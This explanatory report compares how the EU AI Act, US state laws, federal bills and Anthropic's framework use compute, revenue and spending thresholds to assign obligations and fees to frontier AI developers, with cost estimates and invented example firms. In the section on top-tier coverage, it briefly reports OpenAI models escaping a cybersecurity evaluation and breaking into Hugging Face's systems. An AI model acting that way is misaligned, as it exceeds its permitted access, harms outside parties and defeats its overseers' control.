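# Differentiated compute thresholds and fees adjusted to developers' compliance costs

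## Compute thresholds, obligations and fees: the basic ideas

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal obligations. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 operations, and California and New York have one at 10^26. A single threshold imposes the same obligations on every developer above it. But those obligations can strain one company's budget and barely affect another's, and some models could do far more damage than others. Under differentiated regulation, lawmakers try to account for these differences by moving the threshold, changing the obligations above it, or adjusting what the developer pays toward its own supervision.

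### Counting operations

Training a model means running data through a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and adjusting the parameters until the output improves. This is done through simple arithmetic. One arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a different measure, given in FLOP per second. Policy writers sometimes confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second" but correctly uses the figures as totals.

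*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler 2024) illustrates the scale with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 chips running for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

That calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the fraction of full speed they achieved, is one of the two usual ways to count operations. The other starts from the model's design. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 9×10^25 FLOP. The European Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to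 within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

It is harder to decide which operations to include in the total, and there is no agreed standard. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. One of their reasons was that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. That reason is now weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by 2025 the compute used for reasoning training, a later phase that improves a model's problem-solving, was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. The EU counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would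 count nearly all the compute a developer uses for technical work on the project, including abandoned runs and any larger "teacher" model from which the final one learned. They would exclude free, openly available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute thresholds are attractive largely because they can be applied before training begins. A developer planning a large run has to reserve thousands of chips, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model to test. An outsider can also check the figure afterwards using the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing, which reveal nothing about the model's design or data.

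Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. These estimates assume a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic, and exclude the cost of staff and experiments. A high enough threshold therefore leaves out universities and small start-ups without anyone having to check their finances.

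Training compute is less closely connected with danger. Researchers have found that more training compute predictably lowers a model's prediction error (its "loss"), a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imperfect. They would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and would base most of the safeguards on tests of those models.

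The chain has weakened considerably since they wrote. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold can also misrank models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is one of only three models that CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, placed above 10^26. It scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model absent from that list, scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The two results came from different test set-ups, so the gap is approximate. Computation after training also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability that takes 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass might take only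 10^24 if the model can make many attempts or reason at length. It finds no existing regime that attaches an obligation to this later computation.

Compute is still useful as a filter because it is one of the few measures that are available before training and can be audited afterwards. But a moderate difference in compute between two developers is now weak evidence that one is more dangerous, and a law that treats them differently on that basis relies on the weakest part of the argument for using compute.

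Over time, a fixed threshold also covers more developers, including poorer ones, so the developers it covers differ more from one another. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, which lets poorer developers afford to reach the same threshold. CSIS counted about eighteen models above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

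### What a regulator can vary, and on what grounds

Four invented developers make the differences easier to calculate with. All their revenue comes from AI.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual R&D spending | Training compute of its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | $15 billion | 3×10^26 FLOP |
| B | $300 million | $600 million | 2×10^26 FLOP |
| C | none | $2 billion | 2×10^26 FLOP |
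| D | $600 million | $400 million | 4×10^25 FLOP |

A is a big commercial laboratory, but its size is hardly exaggerated. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to the Hindustan Times, in *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). B's research spending is twice what it earns. C sells nothing and is funded by investors. D earns more than B from a model with a fifth of the compute. Even a 30% error in counting compute would not move any of the four across the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold.

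The regulator first chooses a threshold. A uniform threshold of 10^26 covers A, B and C but not D. Suppose the threshold is instead 10^25 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue and 10^26 for everyone else. This adds D because of its revenue, while B and C remain covered because of their compute. Anthropic has recommended a similar threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

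Obligations can vary as well. CSIS found four that recur across American and international frameworks: adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. A regulator could require all four of everyone and add an outside audit only for A. A supervisory fee is a charge on regulated firms that pays for the regulator's work. It is separate from compliance cost, which is what a developer spends or forgoes to meet its obligations, and from a fine, which punishes a breach.

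Relieving a developer of an obligation saves it money but gives up whatever safety the obligation provided. Fee relief gives up no safety, provided someone else funds the regulator, but it leaves the cost of testing unchanged. The reason for granting relief therefore matters, and lawmakers might grant it on three grounds.

One ground for treating developers differently is compliance cost. If the same protection costs much more at one developer than at another, the regulator gets more safety for the money by requiring more of the developer with lower costs. A second ground is expected harm, the probability of damage multiplied by its size, which justifies stricter rules where the danger is greater, whatever the developer's finances. A third is ability to pay, or how much a given bill strains a developer. California's $500 million revenue threshold rests on this third ground. The California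 Department of Technology, in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, describes the threshold's purpose as reaching "well-resourced" developers. However, revenue is a questionable measure of resources, since C has the lowest revenue of the four developers but spends $2 billion a year on research.

B and D show how the grounds can conflict. If compute is the guide to harm, B should face the stricter obligations. If fees depend on revenue, D should pay more, since it earns twice as much, but if they depend on R&D spending, B should. Suppose also that D would have to build a security team, while B already has one because its corporate customers insisted. D's higher compliance cost is then a reason to ask less of it. A legislature that promises "proportionate" rules still has to decide how to weigh these grounds before it can determine what each company owes.

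One sensible answer gives B the heavier obligations and D the heavier fee. The law can do that only if it sets separate thresholds for obligations and fees. If both apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^25, D bears the whole burden, even though B has five times the compute.

### Why a uniform rule bears unevenly

Some compliance work takes about the same effort at any company, which makes it a fixed cost. For example, lawyers and engineers have to write a safety framework whether the research budget is $400 million or $15 billion. Variable costs grow with the developer's activity, because it has to run more tests when it has more models and investigate more incidents when it has more users.

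Write F for the fixed cost, R for the R&D budget, and v for the variable cost as a fraction of that budget. The total is F + vR. Divided by R, it gives the burden as a share of the budget:

burden = v + F/R

The variable part takes the same share of every developer's R&D budget, while the fixed part takes a smaller share as the budget grows. If, for illustration, F is $10 million a year and v is 0.1%, A pays $25 million, or 0.17% of its R&D budget. C pays $12 million (0.6%), B $10.6 million (1.8%) and D $10.4 million (2.6%). A pays more than twice as much as D in dollars, but about a sixteenth as much as a share of budget. As a share of revenue, B pays more than D (3.5% versus 1.7%), and C's share can't be calculated.

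The burden on D does not by itself justify an exemption. If the obligations would prevent $100 million of expected harm from D's model, they are worth the $10.4 million, even if D finds that hard to bear. The case for relief is strong when the rule prevents little harm compared with what it costs, or when the burden would drive out a developer whose presence does more good than harm. With a sharp threshold, a developer incurs all of F as soon as its model crosses the line, so a tiny difference in compute can cost it $10 million.

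### What the regulator cannot see

In the arithmetic above, we assumed that the regulator knows each developer's F and v. In reality, it can check revenue against audited accounts and compute against chip-hour records, but it cannot observe most of the compliance cost. Much of that cost comes from delayed releases and engineers' time away from other projects, and only the developer has a good idea of what those are worth. Whether compliance is cheap or expensive for a developer is its *cost type*, which the regulator does not know.

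Suppose two developers look identical from outside, with the same compute and revenue. A testing obligation would prevent $20 million of expected harm at each, but complying would cost one developer $5 million and the other $40 million. A regulator who knew each developer's cost would impose the obligation only on the low-cost one, for a net gain of $15 million. A regulator who can't tell them apart might impose it on both, for a net loss of $5 million, or on neither, for no gain. The regulator can't learn the costs by asking, because if relief goes to whoever reports a cost of $40 million, both developers will report that amount.

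That lost $15 million illustrates the central difficulty of adjusting rules to compliance costs. Basing the rules on revenue and compute recovers some of the loss only to the extent that they correlate with those costs, and recovers none of it for the two developers in the example. The regulator could instead offer packages of obligations and fees designed so that each developer's best choice reveals its type. Developers may also have private information about things other than cost. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a provider that knows better than the regulator how its AI model would perform on the required evidence, and that decides whether a licence is worth the entry fee. The aim is a set of licences under which providers that meet the requirement expect to gain by entering and the others do not.

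Even a truthful report of high costs can mislead a regulator. A company that has neglected its security for years faces a large bill for catching up, and granting it relief for that reason rewards the neglect.

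## What compliance costs developers, and why the cost differs

The $10 million fixed cost used earlier was invented, and it combined expenses that vary in different ways. Whether a rule burdens small developers most depends on which of these expenses makes up most of the total.

| Cost | When it arises | What it mainly grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up (safety framework, internal procedures, legal advice) | Once, with later revisions | Company size, but weakly |
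| Reporting | Every year and after incidents | Number of jurisdictions and users |
| Testing and system cards | Each new model | Number of models, and weakly with compute |
| Outside audits | Each model or each year | Number of models, and weakly with compute |
| Security | Continuously | Staff and sites with access to the model |
| Delay to release | Each new model | Revenue the model would have earned |

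A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model and what it found.

### What drives each part

Of the compliance costs, set-up is the closest to being fixed. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a new quality management system, the written procedures by which a company checks its own work, costs €193,000 to €330,000 up front and €71,400 a year afterwards. Even this cost is lower at a small company. One expert cited in the study estimated €80,000 to €160,000 for an organisation of 100 people.

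The cost of testing depends much more on how many models a developer releases than on their size. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, assumes that internal testing takes five extra staff three months for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. Internal testing then costs about €363,000 at 10^24 FLOP and €644,000 at 10^26, while the cost of an outside evaluation rises from about €101,000 to €410,000. On these figures, testing four models both ways at 10^24 costs €1.9 million, compared with €1.1 million for one model at 10^26. The growth rates are assumptions, though, and costs could rise much faster for a developer whose models need new kinds of test.

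Security costs depend on how many people can access the model's parameters, or "weights", and from how many buildings. Guards and access controls cost about the same for a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 3×10^26.

Delay can cost a developer far more than the other parts of compliance. Suppose a new model would raise its developer's revenue by 10%. A month's delay then costs A about $167 million, D $5 million and B $2.5 million. The loss is 0.8% of revenue for all three, so delay behaves like a variable cost. If delay makes up most of what a rule costs, the burden is much more even than paperwork costs alone would suggest, and an exemption for small developers has less of a disparity to correct. Delay can still strain some developers more than others. C has no sales to lose, but it uses up investors' money every month it waits for its first product.

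Some developers avoid the wait by not releasing a model in a market at all, and compliance budgets don't include the cost of that decision. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty.

### Estimates for general-purpose models

The Future Society's full estimate adds a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management, bringing the total to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. Its researchers drew on interviews with AI companies and evaluators, published salaries, and the cost of approving cars and medical devices. They estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which they considered the most demanding text under negotiation, rather than the final Act.

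The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 1.34% of the investment in a model at 10^24 and 0.07% at 10^26. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The analysis counts the purchase of a whole computing cluster as part of the investment in each model, which brings the total at 10^26 to almost €2 billion. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting the chips at $70 million. Measured against rental costs, the same compliance costs come to a little over 2% at 10^26 and about 16% at 10^25. The rental figure overstates the burden because it leaves out staff and experiments, while the cluster price understates it.

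Measuring compliance costs against a developer's R&D budget avoids both problems. For D's model, at 4×10^25 FLOP, the Future Society's method gives a cost of roughly $1.3 million, or 0.3% of D's budget. The invented figures used earlier gave 2.6%. Part of the gap arises because the Future Society's total omits the costs of securing the weights and of delay, and counts only work beyond what developers already did. Relief for D looks much less urgent at 0.3% than at 2.6%, but outsiders have barely measured the costs that would help them choose between those figures.

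The official European estimates cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the rules for these systems would add 6–10% to development costs, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Later industry-side figures also cover such systems. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial compliance cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000. That is a lot for a company of that size, but it gives little idea of what a developer with a $400 million research budget would pay to comply for a general-purpose model.

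American official figures need the same care. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites California's estimate of about $55 billion for initial compliance with its consumer privacy act, and $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a children's standards board in an early version of a chatbot bill. The privacy figure covers businesses across the state's economy, and the state itself would have paid for the board, so neither figure shows what California's frontier AI law would cost a company like A or B.

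### Where the $35,000 figure comes from

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) write in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act. They cite *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025), an article about health care that gives a figure of €29,277 (then $34,153) a year for a single "AI unit". That figure comes from the study by Renda and colleagues.

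An AI unit in that study is one product that costs €170,000 to develop. The researchers took five requirements from a 2020 Commission white paper, listed the tasks each would involve, and priced them using standard German government tables of how long administrative work takes. Human oversight came to €7,764, and robustness and accuracy came to €10,733. Training data, record-keeping and information for users made up the rest of the €29,277 total. About €11,000 of that was the company's own labour, and the rest was for outside data and services and additional staff.

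The estimate leaves out legal advice, certification (€16,800 to €23,000 per product) and the quality management system. It also includes the cost of work the company would have done without a law. Allowing for that, and for learning over time, the researchers expected costs in 2025 to be about 36% lower, which would bring the estimate to roughly €18,700.

So a 2021 forecast of compliance costs for one small high-risk product is now presented as what whole companies spend. A company with ten such products could face several times the amount, and one with no high-risk products might face none of these costs. The figure doesn't apply to frontier models, whose developers spend thousands of times more than €170,000.

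The same calculation is the source of another widely repeated figure, 17%, which is €29,277 divided by €170,000. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats it as the share of an AI system's total cost that the Act could account for. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected to such uses in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The 17% applies only to a high-risk system whose developer doesn't already meet any of the requirements.

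CEPS also rejected the Center for Data Innovation's figure of €400,000 for small businesses. It suspected that the Center had added the top set-up cost of a quality management system to a year's maintenance. The sum is defensible as a worst case for the first year, but it is wrong as a cost per product, because a company can use one quality management system for many products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) nevertheless gives €400,000 as the possible cost of bringing some AI systems into compliance.

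### Company size and compliance cost in the wider economy

In American data, the compliance burden does not fall steadily as companies grow, as it would if most compliance costs were fixed. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024) identified which tasks in each occupation relate to regulation and combined this with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002–2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on such tasks under a narrow definition, and 3.33% under a broad one that includes tax compliance.

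The share was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was about 25% higher than the smallest firms'.

Trebbi and colleagues found two causes of this pattern. Large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, as the fixed-cost argument predicts, and small firms are legally exempt from many requirements. Mid-sized firms no longer qualify for the exemptions and don't yet have the economies of scale. Differences in how strictly agencies enforce the rules did not explain the pattern.

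D is in a similar position under a law that starts at $500 million in revenue. It earns just enough to be covered and has a small budget over which to spread the cost. But the burden peaks at mid-sized firms partly because smaller firms get relief, so raising the threshold to spare D would move the problem to the next developer above the new line.

The comparison with AI is limited because frontier developers spend heavily on chips, so a share of wages is a poor guide to their total burden. The study also leaves out forgone profits and does not separately measure the effort of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them. Those start-up costs weigh most on new companies, so the burden on small firms may be higher than the study's estimates.

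### Why developers of similar size face different costs

Compliance costs much less for a developer that already has the right staff. The Future Society's analysis adds five testers to a "red team", a group that attacks its own company's model to find weaknesses, and assumes every covered developer already has one. A developer without a red team must build one. At the salaries in the analysis, a permanent team of five would cost about €1.45 million a year, slightly more than the entire estimated compliance cost for a model at 10^26.

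A developer's past choices also affect its costs. Documenting the sources of training data costs more if the developer didn't record them from the start and has to reconstruct them. CEPS's correction implies that compliance might add 17% to a product's cost for a company that meets none of the high-risk requirements, but very little for one that already meets them all.

Each additional jurisdiction brings more work, much of it repetitive. *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a common compliance framework for Canada, collected figures from 15 organisations that use ordinary AI systems. Assessing one system took three to four weeks per jurisdiction, or 12 to 16 weeks for the average of four jurisdictions, but 60–70% of the documents' content overlapped. If effort is proportional to content, writing the shared part once would cut the work for four jurisdictions roughly in half. The sample is small,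 and the proposal's case depends on the savings. However, frontier laws overlap too, since the same four obligations recur in most of them. Governments could reduce this work for everyone by accepting each other's paperwork, without exempting anybody.

The effect of publishing a model's weights on compliance costs is harder to predict. The developer can't recall or repair downloaded copies, so it has to finish its testing before release, but it saves money on guarding the weights afterwards. Some rules would affect almost only open-weight developers. For example, O'Keefe and Frazier discuss a six-month "adaptation buffer" during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models. This would delay an open-weight developer's release by six months, while a company that sells access through its own servers could carry on as before.

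A regulator can easily see whether a developer publishes its model weights and where it operates, but has much more trouble judging how good its existing safety team is or how well the developer has kept its records.

### How automation could change the bill

All these estimates assume that people do most of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI systems will do a growing share of it. They expect AI to run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other models, handle much of cybersecurity, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. Companies already sell simple versions of such tools. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* examines software that assesses whether an AI system complies, based on a user's description of the system, questionnaire answers or uploaded documents.

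Some compliance costs would remain however capable software tools become. Software can't physically guard a data centre or shorten a six-month waiting period, and some red-teaming requires human judgement by design. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore expect higher remaining costs than the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who has predicted that compliance costs will fall close to zero.

Cheaper paperwork would help small developers most. If automation cut the invented fixed cost from $10 million to $4 million, D's burden would fall from 2.6% of its R&D budget to 1.1%, and A's from 0.17% to 0.13%. Provided small developers can buy the tools at a fair price, automation would give them some of the relief of a small-company exemption while keeping the safety obligations in place.

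The saving also depends on the requirements staying the same. The Parliament's draft of the AI Act required developers to take account of the state of the art in testing. Under a duty like that, cheaper tests may lead regulators to expect more testing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that future AI systems will be too complex and change too quickly for manual compliance, however much developers spend. If so, automation might only keep compliance costs from rising.

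A law passed today takes effect before anyone knows how much automation will reduce compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", which delays a rule's effect until compliance becomes cheap. In their example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that a suitable testing tool exists. The tool would have to identify covered models with error rates of no more than 1%, cost at most $10,000 per test, and be available to every regulated company on fair terms.

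Unlike a compute threshold, the trigger caps compliance costs for every developer. However, it ties the rule's start date to the cost of compliance rather than the level of danger. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that harmful capabilities could arrive before the tools that lower compliance costs, so the rule might not be in force when it is most needed. For catastrophic risks, that is a serious drawback when the rule saves each developer only a few million dollars.

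A legislature could instead apply the rule now and put an end date on the relief. If a developer gets an exemption because its reports cost too much to write, the exemption should lapse once software can write them cheaply. This reasoning does not apply to relief from a mandatory waiting period, because better software will not shorten the wait.

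## How laws and bills sort developers into tiers

The main laws and bills on frontier AI sort developers by training compute, revenue and, in newer proposals, research spending, all of which an official can look up. None of them sorts developers by what compliance costs them. The choice of figure can determine whether a company has any obligations. Company B, with a 2×10^26 FLOP model and $300 million in revenue, would need a yearly outside audit under the main federal bill but would have no obligations under the framework that Anthropic has proposed.

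### The European Union: compute alone

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025. A model trained with more compute than this that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act waives the first two duties for models released openly and free of charge.

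The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause harm across the whole EU market. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The waiver for openly released models no longer applies above this threshold.

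Because the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption, a developer above it can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other evidence, such as how many businesses use it. In practice, the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument. A company like D, at 4×10^25, benefits somewhat from being able to argue for an exception, but it would still have to pay for much of the testing to make its case.

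Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company could therefore use up to 10^26 FLOP to retrain A's model, two and a half times what D used for its entire model, without taking on a developer's duties. One defence of the rule is that A is already responsible for the original, but that much retraining could change the model's behaviour a great deal. If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

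Small companies are not exempt from any of this, although the Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for them to comply. EU law treats a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. C has a $2 billion research budget but no turnover, so it would qualify if it kept its staff below 250 and no larger company controlled it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of the Act's small-business concessions to companies with up to 749 employees, again subject to a financial limit, but it did not propose changing the 10^25 threshold.

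### California, New York and Illinois: compute, then revenue

California set the American pattern with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, use the same two tests.

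The lighter tier in New York's text requires little of developers. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that is closer to a product label than to a safety assessment. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours and may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

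The expensive requirements apply to large frontier developers, a tier that starts at $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they test for catastrophic capabilities, protect unreleased weights and handle risks from using their own models internally. In their release reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months they send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. They also file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

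The RAISE Act's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers, so the tiers differ more than their lists of duties suggest. B and C must report a critical incident within 72 hours, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't. The New York law also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research, however much compute they use.

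Illinois puts its top tier under more outside scrutiny than the other two states do, because it requires audits. According to the National Law Review (2026), from January 2028 a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, and must publish a redacted version of the report. Registration starts in January 2027. The test for entering the top tier is the same in all three states, so a company that crosses $500 million in revenue takes on more obligations at once in Illinois than in California.

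Being in the top tier doesn't guarantee that a law will apply when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI, which is far above the revenue line, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. How the laws define an incident probably explains much of this. New York's definition, which closely follows California's, counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

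### Why New York gave up its spending test

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, regardless of their revenue. The idea came from SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which also combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million training cost.

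The change greatly affected companies that spend more than they earn. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, A's model cost $210 million to train, B's and C's cost $140 million each, and D's cost $28 million. The original Act would therefore have given A, B and C the same full set of duties, but under the revenue test only A has them.

The amended bill gives no reason for the switch, but its definitions follow SB 53 almost word for word. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, with these amendments already agreed, she presented the law as building on California's and creating a common benchmark. The best explanation is that New York wanted to match California, which spares developers a second set of definitions. The switch is not evidence that legislators compared the two variables and found revenue better.

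The spending test had its own weakness, because a threshold fixed in dollars rises in FLOP as the price of computing falls. If that price halves every two years, as the estimate cited earlier implies, the $140 million runs of B and C would cost $70 million two years later, and a new developer could repeat them without reaching the threshold. A's $210 million run would cost $105 million, only just above the threshold. The legislature would have to keep lowering the dollar figure to hold the threshold at the same number of FLOP.

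### The two federal proposals

In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It kept the 10^26 compute threshold and added two revenue thresholds. Developers with less than $50 million in revenue would be exempt from the frontier rules, and those with more than $500 million would be classed as "large". Most of the mandatory duties would begin at $500 million, so McGuireWoods, in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), expected the draft to affect only a small number of leading companies. Large developers would publish frameworks and risk reports, and a licensed auditor would check their compliance. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

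Its successor in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced on July 23 and sorts developers differently. It has three tiers, and the upper two depend on how much a developer and its affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
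| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; registration and a fee |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

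The bill's "large" developers are a different group from the large frontier developers of state law, because the bill's threshold is far lower, at $50 million over three years instead of $500 million in one. The money tests also apply at different times. Suppose C launches its first product in January and earns $50 million a month. In New York it would pass $500 million that autumn but stay in the lighter tier until the following January, because the state's test uses the previous calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals are checked on the first day of every month, so C would enter the middle tier in March. Once the Act's first-year grace period had ended, C would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

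A middle-tier company's auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass. In the top tier, a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as keeping a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. B would face only the audit, while A would face both checks.

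The bill is stricter on its bottom tier than the state laws are. Every frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The bill also defines an incident more broadly, since a loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt.

Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and it was still with them in early September. If it passed, its tiers would largely replace those of the states. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, in a clause aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws.

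A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require every developer above a compute threshold to submit its models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill does not sort these developers into tiers.

### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would cover a developer with a model above that threshold if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

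All covered developers would be in a single tier. Each would test its models for four kinds of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and publish the results. Each would also issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, run a security programme and regularly give an independent evaluator access to its most capable models. Fines would grow with a developer's global revenue.

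Anthropic's framework counts only AI revenue, whereas the states count all the revenue of the corporate group. Suppose a car manufacturer with $50 billion in sales bought B. In New York, B would move from lighter duties to full duties because the group's revenue would count, even though its model hadn't changed. Under Anthropic's test, the purchase would not change B's duties. The states' approach fits the idea that a rich parent can pay for compliance. Anthropic's test instead ties duties to the size of the AI business, which spares a large company with a minor AI project the duties meant for a frontier laboratory.

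### The four developers under each test

The table assumes that each developer has had its current revenue and spending for three years, and that all its research spending would count under the FRONTIER Act.

| Regime | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large | Lighter tier | Lighter tier | Outside |
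| New York's original Act | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Outside |
| June 2026 federal draft | Large | Lighter tier | Outside | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large | Large | Bottom tier | Outside |
| Anthropic's framework | Full duties | Outside | Full duties | Full duties |

Developer A has the full duties everywhere, so the choice of variable matters little to the biggest laboratories, but it does matter to everyone else. Developer D has every duty in Europe and none in America because its model's training compute falls between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

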